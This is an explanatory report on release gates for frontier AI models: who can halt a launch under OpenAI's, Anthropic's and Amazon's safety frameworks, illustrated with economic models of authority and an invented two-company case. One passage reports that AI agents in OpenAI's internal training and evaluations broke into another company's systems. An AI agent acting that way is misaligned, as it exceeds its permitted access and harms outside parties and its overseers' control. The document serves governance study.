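# Who can stop an AI model launch: binding authority and formal release gates

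## What a release gate is and when it binds

A release gate is a review that an AI model should pass before its developer launches it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other companies that build the most capable models describe these reviews in published rules, usually called safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what must happen when a test finds one. Some gates can stop a launch even when the chief executive wants it, while others only put concerns on record and the launch goes ahead as planned. Both kinds can look the same in a flowchart, which shows the order of the steps but rarely who can overrule whom.

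### From finished training to public release

Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, or can publish them for anyone to download.

Testing begins before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 model, describes running capability tests on snapshots taken at several points in training. The company bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend across the earlier snapshots. Testers also use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran others.

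OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the remaining steps in more detail. Staff first settle whether the rules apply. They cover every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but a minor update only if its capabilities jump unexpectedly. Automated tests come next, with scores set beforehand that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to draw them out.

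OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model above its High threshold, and also during development if the model is above its Critical threshold. Staff set out the safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which describes each route to severe harm, the defences against it, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. Severe harm here means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The panel then recommends deployment, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions. The chief executive or a delegate makes the go/no-go decision.

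A model can be released in stages, so a gate can determine who gets access and to which functions, as well as whether the model launches. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying subscribers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and Fortune (2026) reported that it would widen access after watching how the model performed with them.

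### The people at the gate

Five parties recur in this process, under different titles. The table lists them in simplified form, but one person can hold two of the roles, and motives vary.

| Party | What they know best | What they have reason to want |
|---|---|---|
| Launch owner: the person or team responsible for shipping the model | The schedule, the customers, what rivals are about to do | A launch on the planned date, because shipping is the measure of the job |
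| Evaluators: the staff who test capabilities and safeguards | What the model did in the tests, and how far to trust them | Time to finish, and findings that hold up later |
| Advisory group: the panel that reads the reports | The evidence in summary, and how earlier launches compared | A recommendation it can defend, without a name for blocking everything |
| Chief executive | The company's finances, strategy and promises | Commercial success, and no disaster |
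| Board committee: directors with a safety brief | Mostly what management reports to them | Proper oversight; they have less at stake in the exact date |

Those near the top of this table know the tests in detail, but the power to decide lies with those near the bottom. Economists study this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot see everything the first party sees. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, apply the idea to AI developers: at each link in the chain, the people deciding may know more than those who depend on them, and may have stronger reasons to proceed than to pause.

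Amazon's rules show how little separation there can be between developing a model and deciding whether to release it. If a test puts a model over a critical threshold, the evaluators' report goes to the senior vice-president of the team that developed the model, along with the chief security officer and the lawyers. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and reviews their test results as part of a go/no-go decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this passage, scored Amazon 10 per cent on whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk.

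### Gates that document, advise or bind

A documenting gate produces a record, and the launch does not depend on what the record contains. Board notification under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an example. The chief executive and a designated officer approve the company's periodic Risk Report and any deployment plans that rest on it, then share the decision with the board. The board's own approval is required only in one special case. In all other cases, notification helps because directors can ask questions, but it does not hold back the launch.

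An advisory gate produces a recommendation that someone else can reject. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is advisory by design, because the company's leadership receives its recommendations and makes the final decision. A chief executive who ignores a written warning takes a personal risk, and most launches may well follow the panel's view, but the gate's effect still depends on the person receiving the advice.

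At a binding gate, a refusal stops the launch even when the launch owner and the chief executive want it to go ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the poll before a rocket launch, in which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, even if that station cannot persuade the others. The recognised power to do this is called halt authority, which they distinguish from weaker powers: "Not recommend stopping. Not request a delay." OpenAI formally gives this power over releases to a board committee, but *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee's chair would not say whether it had ever used it.

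Software engineers draw similar distinctions for automated checks. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a design for testing AI systems that look up documents before answering, in which each measurement is set to "observe", "review" or "block". A failed "observe" measurement appears in the report but doesn't affect the release. A failed "review" measurement sends the release to a person. A single failed "block" measurement on one test item blocks the whole release, however well the other items scored. The design still treats the gate as a way to escalate to humans, not as an autonomous verdict. A "block" result therefore doesn't bind the organisation by itself, because somebody can still decide to release after reading it.

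A working test of whether a gate binds is whether a refusal would hold if both the launch owner and the chief executive wanted to ship. If only the launch owner wants to ship and the chief executive sides with the reviewers, the chief executive stops the launch, and the outcome doesn't show whether the reviewers could have stopped it on their own.

The delay of OpenAI's Astra shows that a test result can slow a very valuable launch. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and launched the model two days later. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release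 had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of a pause after a security incident and partly for extra safety work. But OpenAI announced the delay as its own choice, so the case is little evidence of what would have happened if management had objected.

### What happens when nobody decides

Gates also differ in what happens when nobody makes a decision. A process is default-closed if nothing ships until someone approves it, and default-open if the launch goes ahead on its date unless someone intervenes. The difference matters most when evidence is late or reviewers cannot agree, since these delays favour the launch owner in a default-open process but leave them needing to get the missing approval in a default-closed one. *AGO AI Quality Gate* leans towards default-closed because a release goes to manual review, rather than passing by default, if a test item yields no usable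 measurement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, uses default-closed wording. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless" the company adds measures that reduce it sufficiently. Staff must also write down why they consider the risk acceptable and what could change that view. The decision itself is covered by the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive or a delegate accepts the residual risk and approves the launch. A default-closed gate may therefore not be binding, because the person who wants to launch may also have the power to approve it.

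### One test result in two companies

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, follow the same release flowchart: capability tests, safeguard tests, review meeting, decision, rollout. Each plans to launch a model in eleven days. At each company, evaluators make fifty attempts to bypass the model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. Both companies had set a limit of two successes before testing, but at both the evaluators succeed fourteen times.

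At Alder, the evaluators send the result to the launch owner, who prepares the papers for the review meeting. The fourteen successes appear on page nine, beside a note that engineers are working on a fix. At Birch, they send the same result to the launch owner and the reviewers the same afternoon, so the reviewers read it in the evaluators' own words before anyone summarises it.

Both review panels discuss whether the attacks were realistic and conclude that the safeguards are not good enough. Under Alder's rules, the limit of two is a guide to judgement, so the panel weighs it against the coming fix and recommends a three-week delay. Birch's panel records a refusal, because its rules require one for any result above the limit until a repeat test comes in below it.

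Both chief executives read the file and disagree with their panels. A competitor is about to launch, the fix looks nearly ready, and each believes monitoring will catch serious misuse in the meantime. Alder's chief executive has the right to accept the remaining risk, and signs. Birch's chief executive can only appeal to a board committee, which asks for the repeat test.

The last difference is in the release system. Alder's launch owner controls the switch that opens the model to customers, and the scheduled launch goes ahead on the eleventh day. At Birch, the switch also needs a second credential, which the reviewers hold, and the model does not launch that day.

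The outcomes differed because Birch's chief executive could not override the panel's refusal. If Birch had given its chief executive the right to accept the risk, as Alder did, and had required reviewers to then release the credential, the model would have shipped there too. Without the second credential, the refusal would have held only if the launch owner chose to obey it. The other differences mattered less. Early, unfiltered information made Birch's panel harder to steer, but Alder's panel reached the same conclusion without it. The fixed limit avoided an argument.

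### Why the launch is a checkpoint, and why it can come too late

A launch has a date and an identifiable decision, and for some launches it is the last point at which refusal can have any effect. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people hold copies that the developer cannot recall. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent it beforehand. They add that once the weights are public, a supervisor can no longer oversee the model from inside a company.

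A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, tighten the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Withdrawal ends future use but cannot undo what users have already done. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) sets out a range of options for a release committee: hosted access, early access for selected users, release of weights with safeguards, or no release of weights. It also calls for a memorandum stating what would reopen the decision, such as evidence that users are removing the safeguards. Reopening the decision can lead to the withdrawal of a hosted model, but once weights are published, it can inform only the next release.

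OpenAI's rules treat releasing a model's weights as a new deployment if the existing reports no longer apply, even when the model has not changed. They also call for tougher testing when OpenAI plans to release weights. Testers may then fine-tune the model (train it further for a narrow purpose), as an attacker with a copy could.

But a gate at public release does not cover the weeks or months before it, when developers use new models for their own coding and research. This is called internal deployment. Models can also do damage during testing. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes strengthening safeguards "across all stages of the training process". The company's 2025 framework already covered significant agents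 that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public. The model is already in use by then, so this commitment does not gate internal deployment.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and want a record of the earlier ones that made it inevitable. By the week of the launch, a company may have promised dates to customers and reserved computing capacity. A reviewer who first sees the model that week can still refuse the release, but refusing is far more disruptive than it would have been a few months earlier.

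The same authors name information, independence, time and practical power as conditions for real control. The case of Alder and Birch suggests more specific conditions that might make such a refusal hold, such as a limit on who may override the reviewers and a release system that blocks a launch without their approval. Other candidates are rules that keep a launch from skipping review, protection for the person who refuses, and a power to halt launches held by a regulator, a court or another outsider. A written right to refuse is easier for outsiders to check than any of these, because it appears in a published text.

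## Why a formal right to refuse can have no effect

A written rule can give someone the right to refuse a launch while someone else controls whether it goes ahead. Economists call the right to decide under a rule, charter or contract "formal authority", and effective control over the decision "real authority". *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains the gap between them mainly by what each person knows. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but will let it stand if the subordinate knows much more and the two want broadly similar things.

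### Knowing too little to refuse

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal hires an agent to look into several possible projects, as a board might with its management. The organisation can carry out one project or none. In a launch, the principal is whoever may refuse it and the agent is the launch owner. At the start, neither can tell the projects apart. The principal has probability E of learning every project's payoffs, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. If the principal learns the payoffs, they pick the best project, whatever the agent recommended. Otherwise they approve the agent's choice, because a blind pick could turn out worse.

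The agent therefore has real authority whenever the agent knows the payoffs and the principal doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a board committee learns the payoffs for one launch in five (E = 0.2) and the launch owner learns them for nine in ten (e = 0.9). The launch owner then has real authority over 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of launches and the committee over 20 per cent, although the committee holds the formal right in every case. A part-time board committee like OpenAI's may well be a principal that seldom learns the payoffs.

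In the remaining 8 per cent of cases, nobody knows enough to choose. The model assumes that an ignorant agent recommends inaction, so no project goes forward. Under a default-open gate, however, a scheduled launch goes ahead in those cases even though nobody has understood it.

If only one side knows the payoffs, that side gets its way whoever holds formal authority. The formal right to refuse changes the outcome only when both sides know the payoffs, which in the example happens 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time.

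A principal could investigate more, but often has little reason to. Let B be the principal's gain from the best project, α the share of B it can expect from the agent's preferred project, and e the chance that the agent knows the payoffs. Knowing the payoffs itself is then worth (1 − αe)B to the principal. If B is 100 and e is 0.9, that is 55 when α is 0.5 but only 19 when α is 0.9. In this example, a committee that trusts its launch team to deliver 90% of the best gain has about a third as much reason to check as one that expects 50%, which is sensible as long as the team deserves that trust.

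Deadlines also discourage checking. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who can start investigating only once the proposal arrives, and whose product becomes obsolete when a rival brings out something better after a time T. Every week of checking is a week of lost sales. Ignoring interest, the principal approves without checking if α/(1 − α) is at least hT, where h is the initial chance per week of finding out the truth. With illustrative values of α = 0.7 and h = 0.1, checking is worthwhile only if the product will stay ahead for more than about 23 weeks. With a twelve-week lead, the principal approves immediately. Aghion and Tirole add that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to accept the annual report as it stands.

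These results assume that the principal would rather have any project the agent might seriously propose than no project at all, which is a poor fit for dangerous AI models. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption in a footnote. If one candidate project would seriously harm the principal, and the agent can prove which projects would not, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent provides that proof. A committee that knows little can therefore still hold up a launch by refusing to sign without evidence, but it must be able to verify that evidence. If the launch team can offer only its own assurance, the committee has to either trust the team or refuse without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

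A right to refuse can reduce the information that reaches the person who holds it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent can choose whether to share information that would make the principal's investigation easier. An agent who might be overruled gains from sharing only if β is greater than e, where β is the share of their own best outcome they can expect when the principal chooses. A launch owner with e = 0.9 would therefore gain only if they expected a well-informed committee's decision to give them more than 90 per cent of what they want. An agent whom nobody can overrule has no such reason to withhold information. Real engineers also have consciences and legal duties, so the formula probably exaggerates how much they would withhold. But it still supports sending test results straight to the reviewers, as the invented company Birch did.

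Some organisations let the agent proceed without approval and allow the principal to step in afterwards. Stopping at that point does harm, such as broken contracts or a public retreat, so the principal intervenes only when the expected loss from continuing is greater. If cancelling an announced launch would cause a loss of 40 and a fault would cause a loss of 35, the principal lets the launch go ahead even with full knowledge of the fault.

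### A veto that the chief executive can take back

Aghion and Tirole allow for a contract that gives an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that an organisation cannot grant such a right. They argue that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. A boss can promise to respect someone else's decisions, but the promise has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because the continuing relationship is worth more than the gain from breaking it. Economists call this a relational contract.

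As an invented example, suppose that honouring the reviewers' veto is worth 5 a year to the chief executive, because good evaluators stay and the company avoids some accidents. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, 5 a year for ever is worth 5/0.1 = 50 today. Overruling the reviewers once loses all of that value, since nobody will believe the promise to honour the veto again. The chief executive therefore does better to accept a veto on a launch worth 30, but to overrule a veto on one worth 80.

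The veto fails on the most valuable launches, which are often the ones that most need a check. Years of respected refusals on small products are therefore weak evidence that a refusal would be respected on the flagship. Aghion and Tirole similarly find that a patient boss who deals with many subordinates may earn a reputation for leaving minor decisions alone while still overruling people on important ones.

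The same arithmetic shows how a veto can weaken even if the rule doesn't change. If the chief executive expects to leave soon, or believes that the next two years will decide who wins the market, a discount rate of 20 per cent may be more realistic. The promise is then worth only 25, so the launch worth 30 also goes ahead. The veto also weakens as launches become more valuable. At the original discount rate, honouring the veto would have to be worth at least 8 a year to block a launch worth 80.

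A chief executive loses little by overriding a veto if nobody hears about it, but may lose the full 50 if staff, directors and customers find out. A duty to report overrides could therefore strengthen a veto, even though the chief executive can still override it.

How far this applies to an AI developer depends on who has authority over the chief executive. A board willing to enforce the reviewers' veto takes the decision away from the chief executive. But the board is then the top of the organisation, so Baker and colleagues' argument also applies to its promise to enforce the veto. The argument stops applying only when someone outside the company can enforce the right to refuse.

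### How many reviewers have to agree

Even reviewers with full authority make mistakes, and the way a company combines their verdicts changes which mistakes get through. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compare two arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project must pass two screens in turn. In what they call a polyarchy, a project rejected by one screen goes to the other, and either can accept it. Their main examples are bureaucracies and markets, but they say the analysis also has implications for large businesses.

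If two reviewers make mistakes independently and each approves a model with probability p, the model passes with probability p² when both must approve (in series) and p(2 − p) when either approval is enough (in parallel). The table applies these formulas to hypothetical reviewers who each approve 30 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of safe ones.

| Rule | Approval rate for unsafe models | Approval rate for safe models |
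|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 90% |
| Two reviewers, either can block | 9% | 81% |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 51% | 99% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 22% | 97% |

Voting lies between the two extremes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) examines how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given both kinds of mistake and the cost of each evaluation.

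Sah and Stiglitz choose between the two-reviewer rules by asking what should happen when the reviewers disagree. If 90 of 100 proposed launches are safe, the reviewers in the table will disagree about 16 of the safe models and four of the unsafe ones. Letting either reviewer block is therefore worthwhile if an unsafe launch does more than about four times as much harm as a safe launch does good. A model that could help someone cause mass casualties easily meets that condition. But if only one launch in a thousand is unsafe, the harm must be nearly 430 times the good, and a company could reasonably decide that a second blocking reviewer is a poor use of time on low-risk updates.

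A second reviewer may also change how the first behaves. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers who set their own thresholds to maximise profit are less strict when both must approve a project than when either can, because each knows the other can still reject it. Suppose both blocking reviewers relax until each approves half of the unsafe models and 97 per cent of the safe ones. Together they approve 25 per cent of unsafe models, against 30 per cent for the single strict reviewer. In the model, relaxing is rational because it lets through good projects that two strict reviews would have rejected. A company therefore cannot work out how strong a gate is by counting the signatures it requires.

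A launch owner can also resubmit a model after a refusal, whereas Sah and Stiglitz assume that no screen sees the same project twice. If the model has not changed and each review is independent, three attempts give an unsafe model a 66 per cent chance of passing the single reviewer, and a 25 per cent chance of passing two who can each block. Reviewers remember earlier rounds, so the real figures should be lower. Repeated attempts still work like reviewers in parallel, because one approval is enough. Requiring the owner to show what has changed since the refusal would limit this effect.

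The wording of a release rule can also determine whether a refusal stops a launch. "Launch only if both reviewers approve" and "launch unless either reviewer vetoes" stop the same models if communicating takes no effort and every message arrives. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a veto creates extra work, because the reviewer has to tell others which projects to leave alone. If a reviewer's message is lost, the approval rule delays the launch, while the veto rule lets it go ahead.

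### Review adopted for appearances

The explanations so far assume that everyone wants the gate to work, even if ignorance, temptation or error defeats it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations set up departments and procedures to coordinate their work, but also because courts, investors and the public expect them to, and that meeting these expectations brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work.

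One of their examples resembles a release gate. Once workplace safety had become a public issue, firms needed safety rules, departments and programmes. They also needed No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", to avoid charges of negligence or even closure. Another example is an economic analysis that reassures investors even if nobody in the firm reads or believes it. After a failure, managers can use it to show that they followed a prudent procedure. A developer could use a thick file of model evaluations in the same way.

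Conforming to outside expectations can make an organisation less efficient. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations respond by decoupling, which means separating their formal structure from their daily work and relying on confidence and good faith instead of inspection. They expect decoupling more where outsiders struggle to judge what an organisation produces, as with schools and research departments, than where customers can test the product. An AI developer faces both conditions. Customers notice within days if a model writes bad code, but they can't see whether a review removed a small chance of catastrophe. They are therefore likely to penalise a developer more reliably for a poor model than for a review that has no effect.

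Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the idea to frontier AI, where a committee may have no influence, or a supervisor may be independent on paper but unable to get the information needed to intervene. This is partly why they want developers to identify a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested.

A committee can approve launch after launch because it is poorly informed or because it exists only for show. A clear report, sent early, may lead a poorly informed committee to refuse. But if the committee exists only for show, the launch would go ahead whatever the report contained, because nobody intended the committee's decision to count.

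Meyer and Rowan support their theory with examples and do not measure how often decoupling occurs. A structure adopted for appearances can also come to have a real effect. A safety department hires people who believe in the work, and a published promise gives employees and courts something to hold the company to. Still, the theory implies that the spread of similar-looking gates across the industry is poor evidence that any of them can stop a launch.

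### Multiplying the steps

Stopping an unsafe launch takes several steps, and a failure at any of them is enough to let the model out. A simple formula combines them:

**share of unsafe launches stopped = coverage × detection × willingness to refuse × (1 − override rate) × execution**

The table gives each link an invented value and works out what would happen if a company perfected that link alone.

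| Link | What has to happen | Illustrative value | Total if this link were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The model enters the gate | 0.90 | 43% |
| Detection | Reviewers recognise that it is unsafe | 0.80 | 48% |
| Willingness to refuse | They refuse, knowing what it will cost them | 0.80 | 48% |
| 1 − override rate | Nobody overrules the refusal | 0.70 | 55% |
| Execution | The refusal keeps the model from customers | 0.95 | 40% |

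Multiplying the values gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.38, so 62 out of 100 unsafe launches go ahead even though every step works at least 70 per cent of the time. A company with five equally reliable steps would need each to work about 98 per cent of the time to stop 90 per cent of unsafe launches.

Improving the weakest link, in this example the override rate, raises the total most, in large part because it has the most room to improve. A five-point improvement in any link adds between two and three points to the total, so cost should weigh heavily in the choice of which to improve. A second review panel, as good as the first and equally able to block a launch, would raise detection from 0.8 to 0.96 if the two panels' mistakes were independent, and the total from 38 to 46 per cent. Halving the override rate would raise the total to 47 per cent, and may need only a change in who can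 sign. On Baker and colleagues' reasoning, though, whoever made that change could undo it when a valuable enough launch came along.

Multiplying the five values gives an exact result if each value describes only the launches that got through the earlier steps. For example, willingness to refuse has to be the share of refusals among models that the reviewers had already recognised as unsafe. Multiplying five general averages can give the wrong result because it treats the steps as independent.

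The links probably aren't independent, since a very valuable launch puts pressure on several of them at once. Suppose half of a company's unsafe launches are routine updates and half are flagships, with the same coverage and execution as before. For the routine updates, detection is 0.9, willingness is 0.95, and 95 per cent of refusals stand. For the flagships, the figures are 0.7, 0.65 and 45 per cent. The averages of the two groups match the values in the table, but the gate stops 69 per cent of the unsafe updates and only 18 per cent of the unsafe flagships. The combined figure of 43 per cent is higher than the formula's 38 per cent and doesn't show how weak the gate is on the biggest launches.

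The links also affect each other. Reviewers who expect the chief executive to overrule them have less reason to refuse, so fewer overrides may bring more refusals. Cutting the override rate from 30 to 10 per cent raises the total to 49 per cent if nothing else changes. If willingness to refuse also rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the total reaches 55 per cent. A company's record of overrides is therefore hard to interpret. It may report none because its chief executive respects every refusal, or because its reviewers have stopped refusing. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures authority by counting how often superiors overrule people has to allow for self-censorship, because people stop proposing what they expect to be rejected.

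## Who decides under the developers' own rules

Under OpenAI's published rules, the chief executive can launch a model against the advice of the company's safety panel. At Anthropic, the chief executive needs a second signature from a designated officer. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust is a separate body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors.

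Other developers often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The last row of the table gives the paper's general findings.

| Rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What happens on disagreement | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
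| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | The chief executive can reject the panel's advice or decide without it | Version 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | A Risk Report sets out the reasoning; the Trust can request outside review | Chief executive and a designated officer | The board learns of the decision; it and the Trust must approve if the case rests partly on marginal risk | Both signatories must approve, so either can withhold approval | Version 3.3, 26 May 2026 |
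| Most of the twelve frameworks scored in 2025 | Usually no dedicated executive risk officer | Often unclear | Often unclear who holds a veto | Phrases such as "may consider" leave a pause to the company's discretion | Versions in force in 2025 |

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI announced the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* assigned the group to help the company's leadership and board be "best prepared" for safety decisions. The April 2025 version keeps the group advisory and leaves the final decision to "leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a delegate.

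The panel cannot hold up a launch by taking its time. Leadership can decide without its participation, and OpenAI says explicitly that the panel has no ability to "filibuster". This protects the company from a panel that never reaches a conclusion, but the rule makes no exception for a panel that wants another test because the evidence is worrying.

Leadership also appoints the panel's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. OpenAI says this is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. The chair, a role OpenAI expects to rotate, makes the panel's final decisions when they are needed. A chief executive who dislikes a member's advice can therefore replace that member within a year, and the framework has no rule against doing so sooner. Members who want another term have a reason to avoid being seen as obstructive.

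The panel makes some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it has the final say when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. This second power determines whether a model goes through the release gate at all, so on paper it is stronger than any power the panel has over the launch itself. However, leadership's right to decide without the panel has no stated exception here either.

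OpenAI asks the panel to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible, since the panel might otherwise demand unnecessary tests. But it also means that the panel has to justify any disruption to a launch date that nobody has to justify.

An override would leave a record inside the company. Staff document the panel's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. By Baker and colleagues' reasoning, this gives the chief executive more to lose from an override. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model, but its list of promised public disclosures does not include the panel's recommendation.

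Above the chief executive, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. A launch can go ahead unless the board intervenes, so this check is weaker than a required approval.

The chief executive also has the final say over changes to the framework. The panel reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then follows the same decision process as a launch. The chief executive can therefore rewrite the rules meant to restrain their own decisions, unless the board intervenes.

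### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had concluded that the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Astra's possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face break-in had prompted the change.

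In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the rules before any of its models reached a Critical level. For cyber capabilities at that level, the framework also called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework and then launched it, so the old decision roles still applied.

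There was no known rewrite of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated specification of model behaviour and a tool for stopping AI workloads, but no new framework. The roles set in April 2025 therefore still appear to be in force.

OpenAI has meanwhile changed its practice without waiting for the document. Constantin reports that the company made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 per cent more computing. Management can evidently impose a demanding safety rule on its engineers at short notice. Because it adopts such a rule on its own authority, it can also drop the rule without anyone else's consent.

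A later post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes reviews well before launch. The company divides a model's life into research in sealed-off environments, use by its own staff and release to others, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This partly addresses the problem of a reviewer first seeing the model in launch week. The roles are less definite, because the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which doesn't commit OpenAI to showing the panel every case.

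The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 doesn't replace any of this. When it published the document, OpenAI called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach. The two overlap, but they differ in what they count as a serious risk:

| | *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Compliance with Californian and European rules |
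| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risk categories | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Use inside the company | Significant internal agents; safeguards during development at the Critical level | Some internal use, for risks from models that get round oversight |

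The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has a narrower purpose than the *Preparedness Framework* but covers some smaller disasters. A model that could help someone kill 200 people in one attack would present a systemic risk under the newer framework but fall short of the severe harm that the *Preparedness Framework* addresses. Such a model "may be approved" under the newer framework if the remaining risk is acceptable. In that passage, OpenAI gives the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts a part in the written justification but does not say who approves the model.

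### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's two-signature rule resembles Sah and Stiglitz's arrangement in which either of two reviewers can block a project. Whether the officer can stop a determined chief executive depends on what happens to an officer who refuses to sign. If the chief executive can quickly appoint a replacement who will sign, the refusal only delays the launch.

If a decision to proceed rests partly on a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what other models already pose, the chief executive and the officer cannot make it by themselves. The board and the Trust must also be involved. Suppose tests show that a new model would noticeably help someone build a biological weapon, but a rival's model already gives nearly the same help. The new model's overall risk is high, but its marginal risk is low. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's Risk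 Reports assess both, so the company can signal that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptable even while it proceeds.

It makes sense to require more approval here, because every developer can argue that its rivals have already created the danger. If they all accept that argument, each release makes the next one easier to justify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

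OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument, with different limits. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions give outsiders something to check, but the framework requires no separate board approval, so the chief executive would still decide whether OpenAI had met them.

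Anthropic has also made it easier for the Trust to inform itself. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), version 3.2 of the policy, in force from 29 April 2026, lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The company must also brief the Trust regularly. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these changes make the Trust more likely to learn the payoffs, but they don't give it a veto over ordinary launches.

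Someone also has to decide which rules a model triggers, and that is becoming harder. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every clearly more capable successor to an earlier model. OpenAI's determinations also rest on what it calls holistic judgement. When no fixed score settles the classification and the evidence leaves room for argument, whoever makes the classification has considerable power over the launch.

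Employees at both companies can report suspected breaches of the rules, but the reporting channels don't give them authority to halt a launch. Anthropic had an anonymous channel under its 2025 policy, and in March 2026 it announced more channels and a way to make informal enquiries. OpenAI promises to investigate reported breaches and take corrective action if it confirms them.

Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it considers a pause appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one, though there was little doubt that management already had that freedom.

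### How the published rules scored

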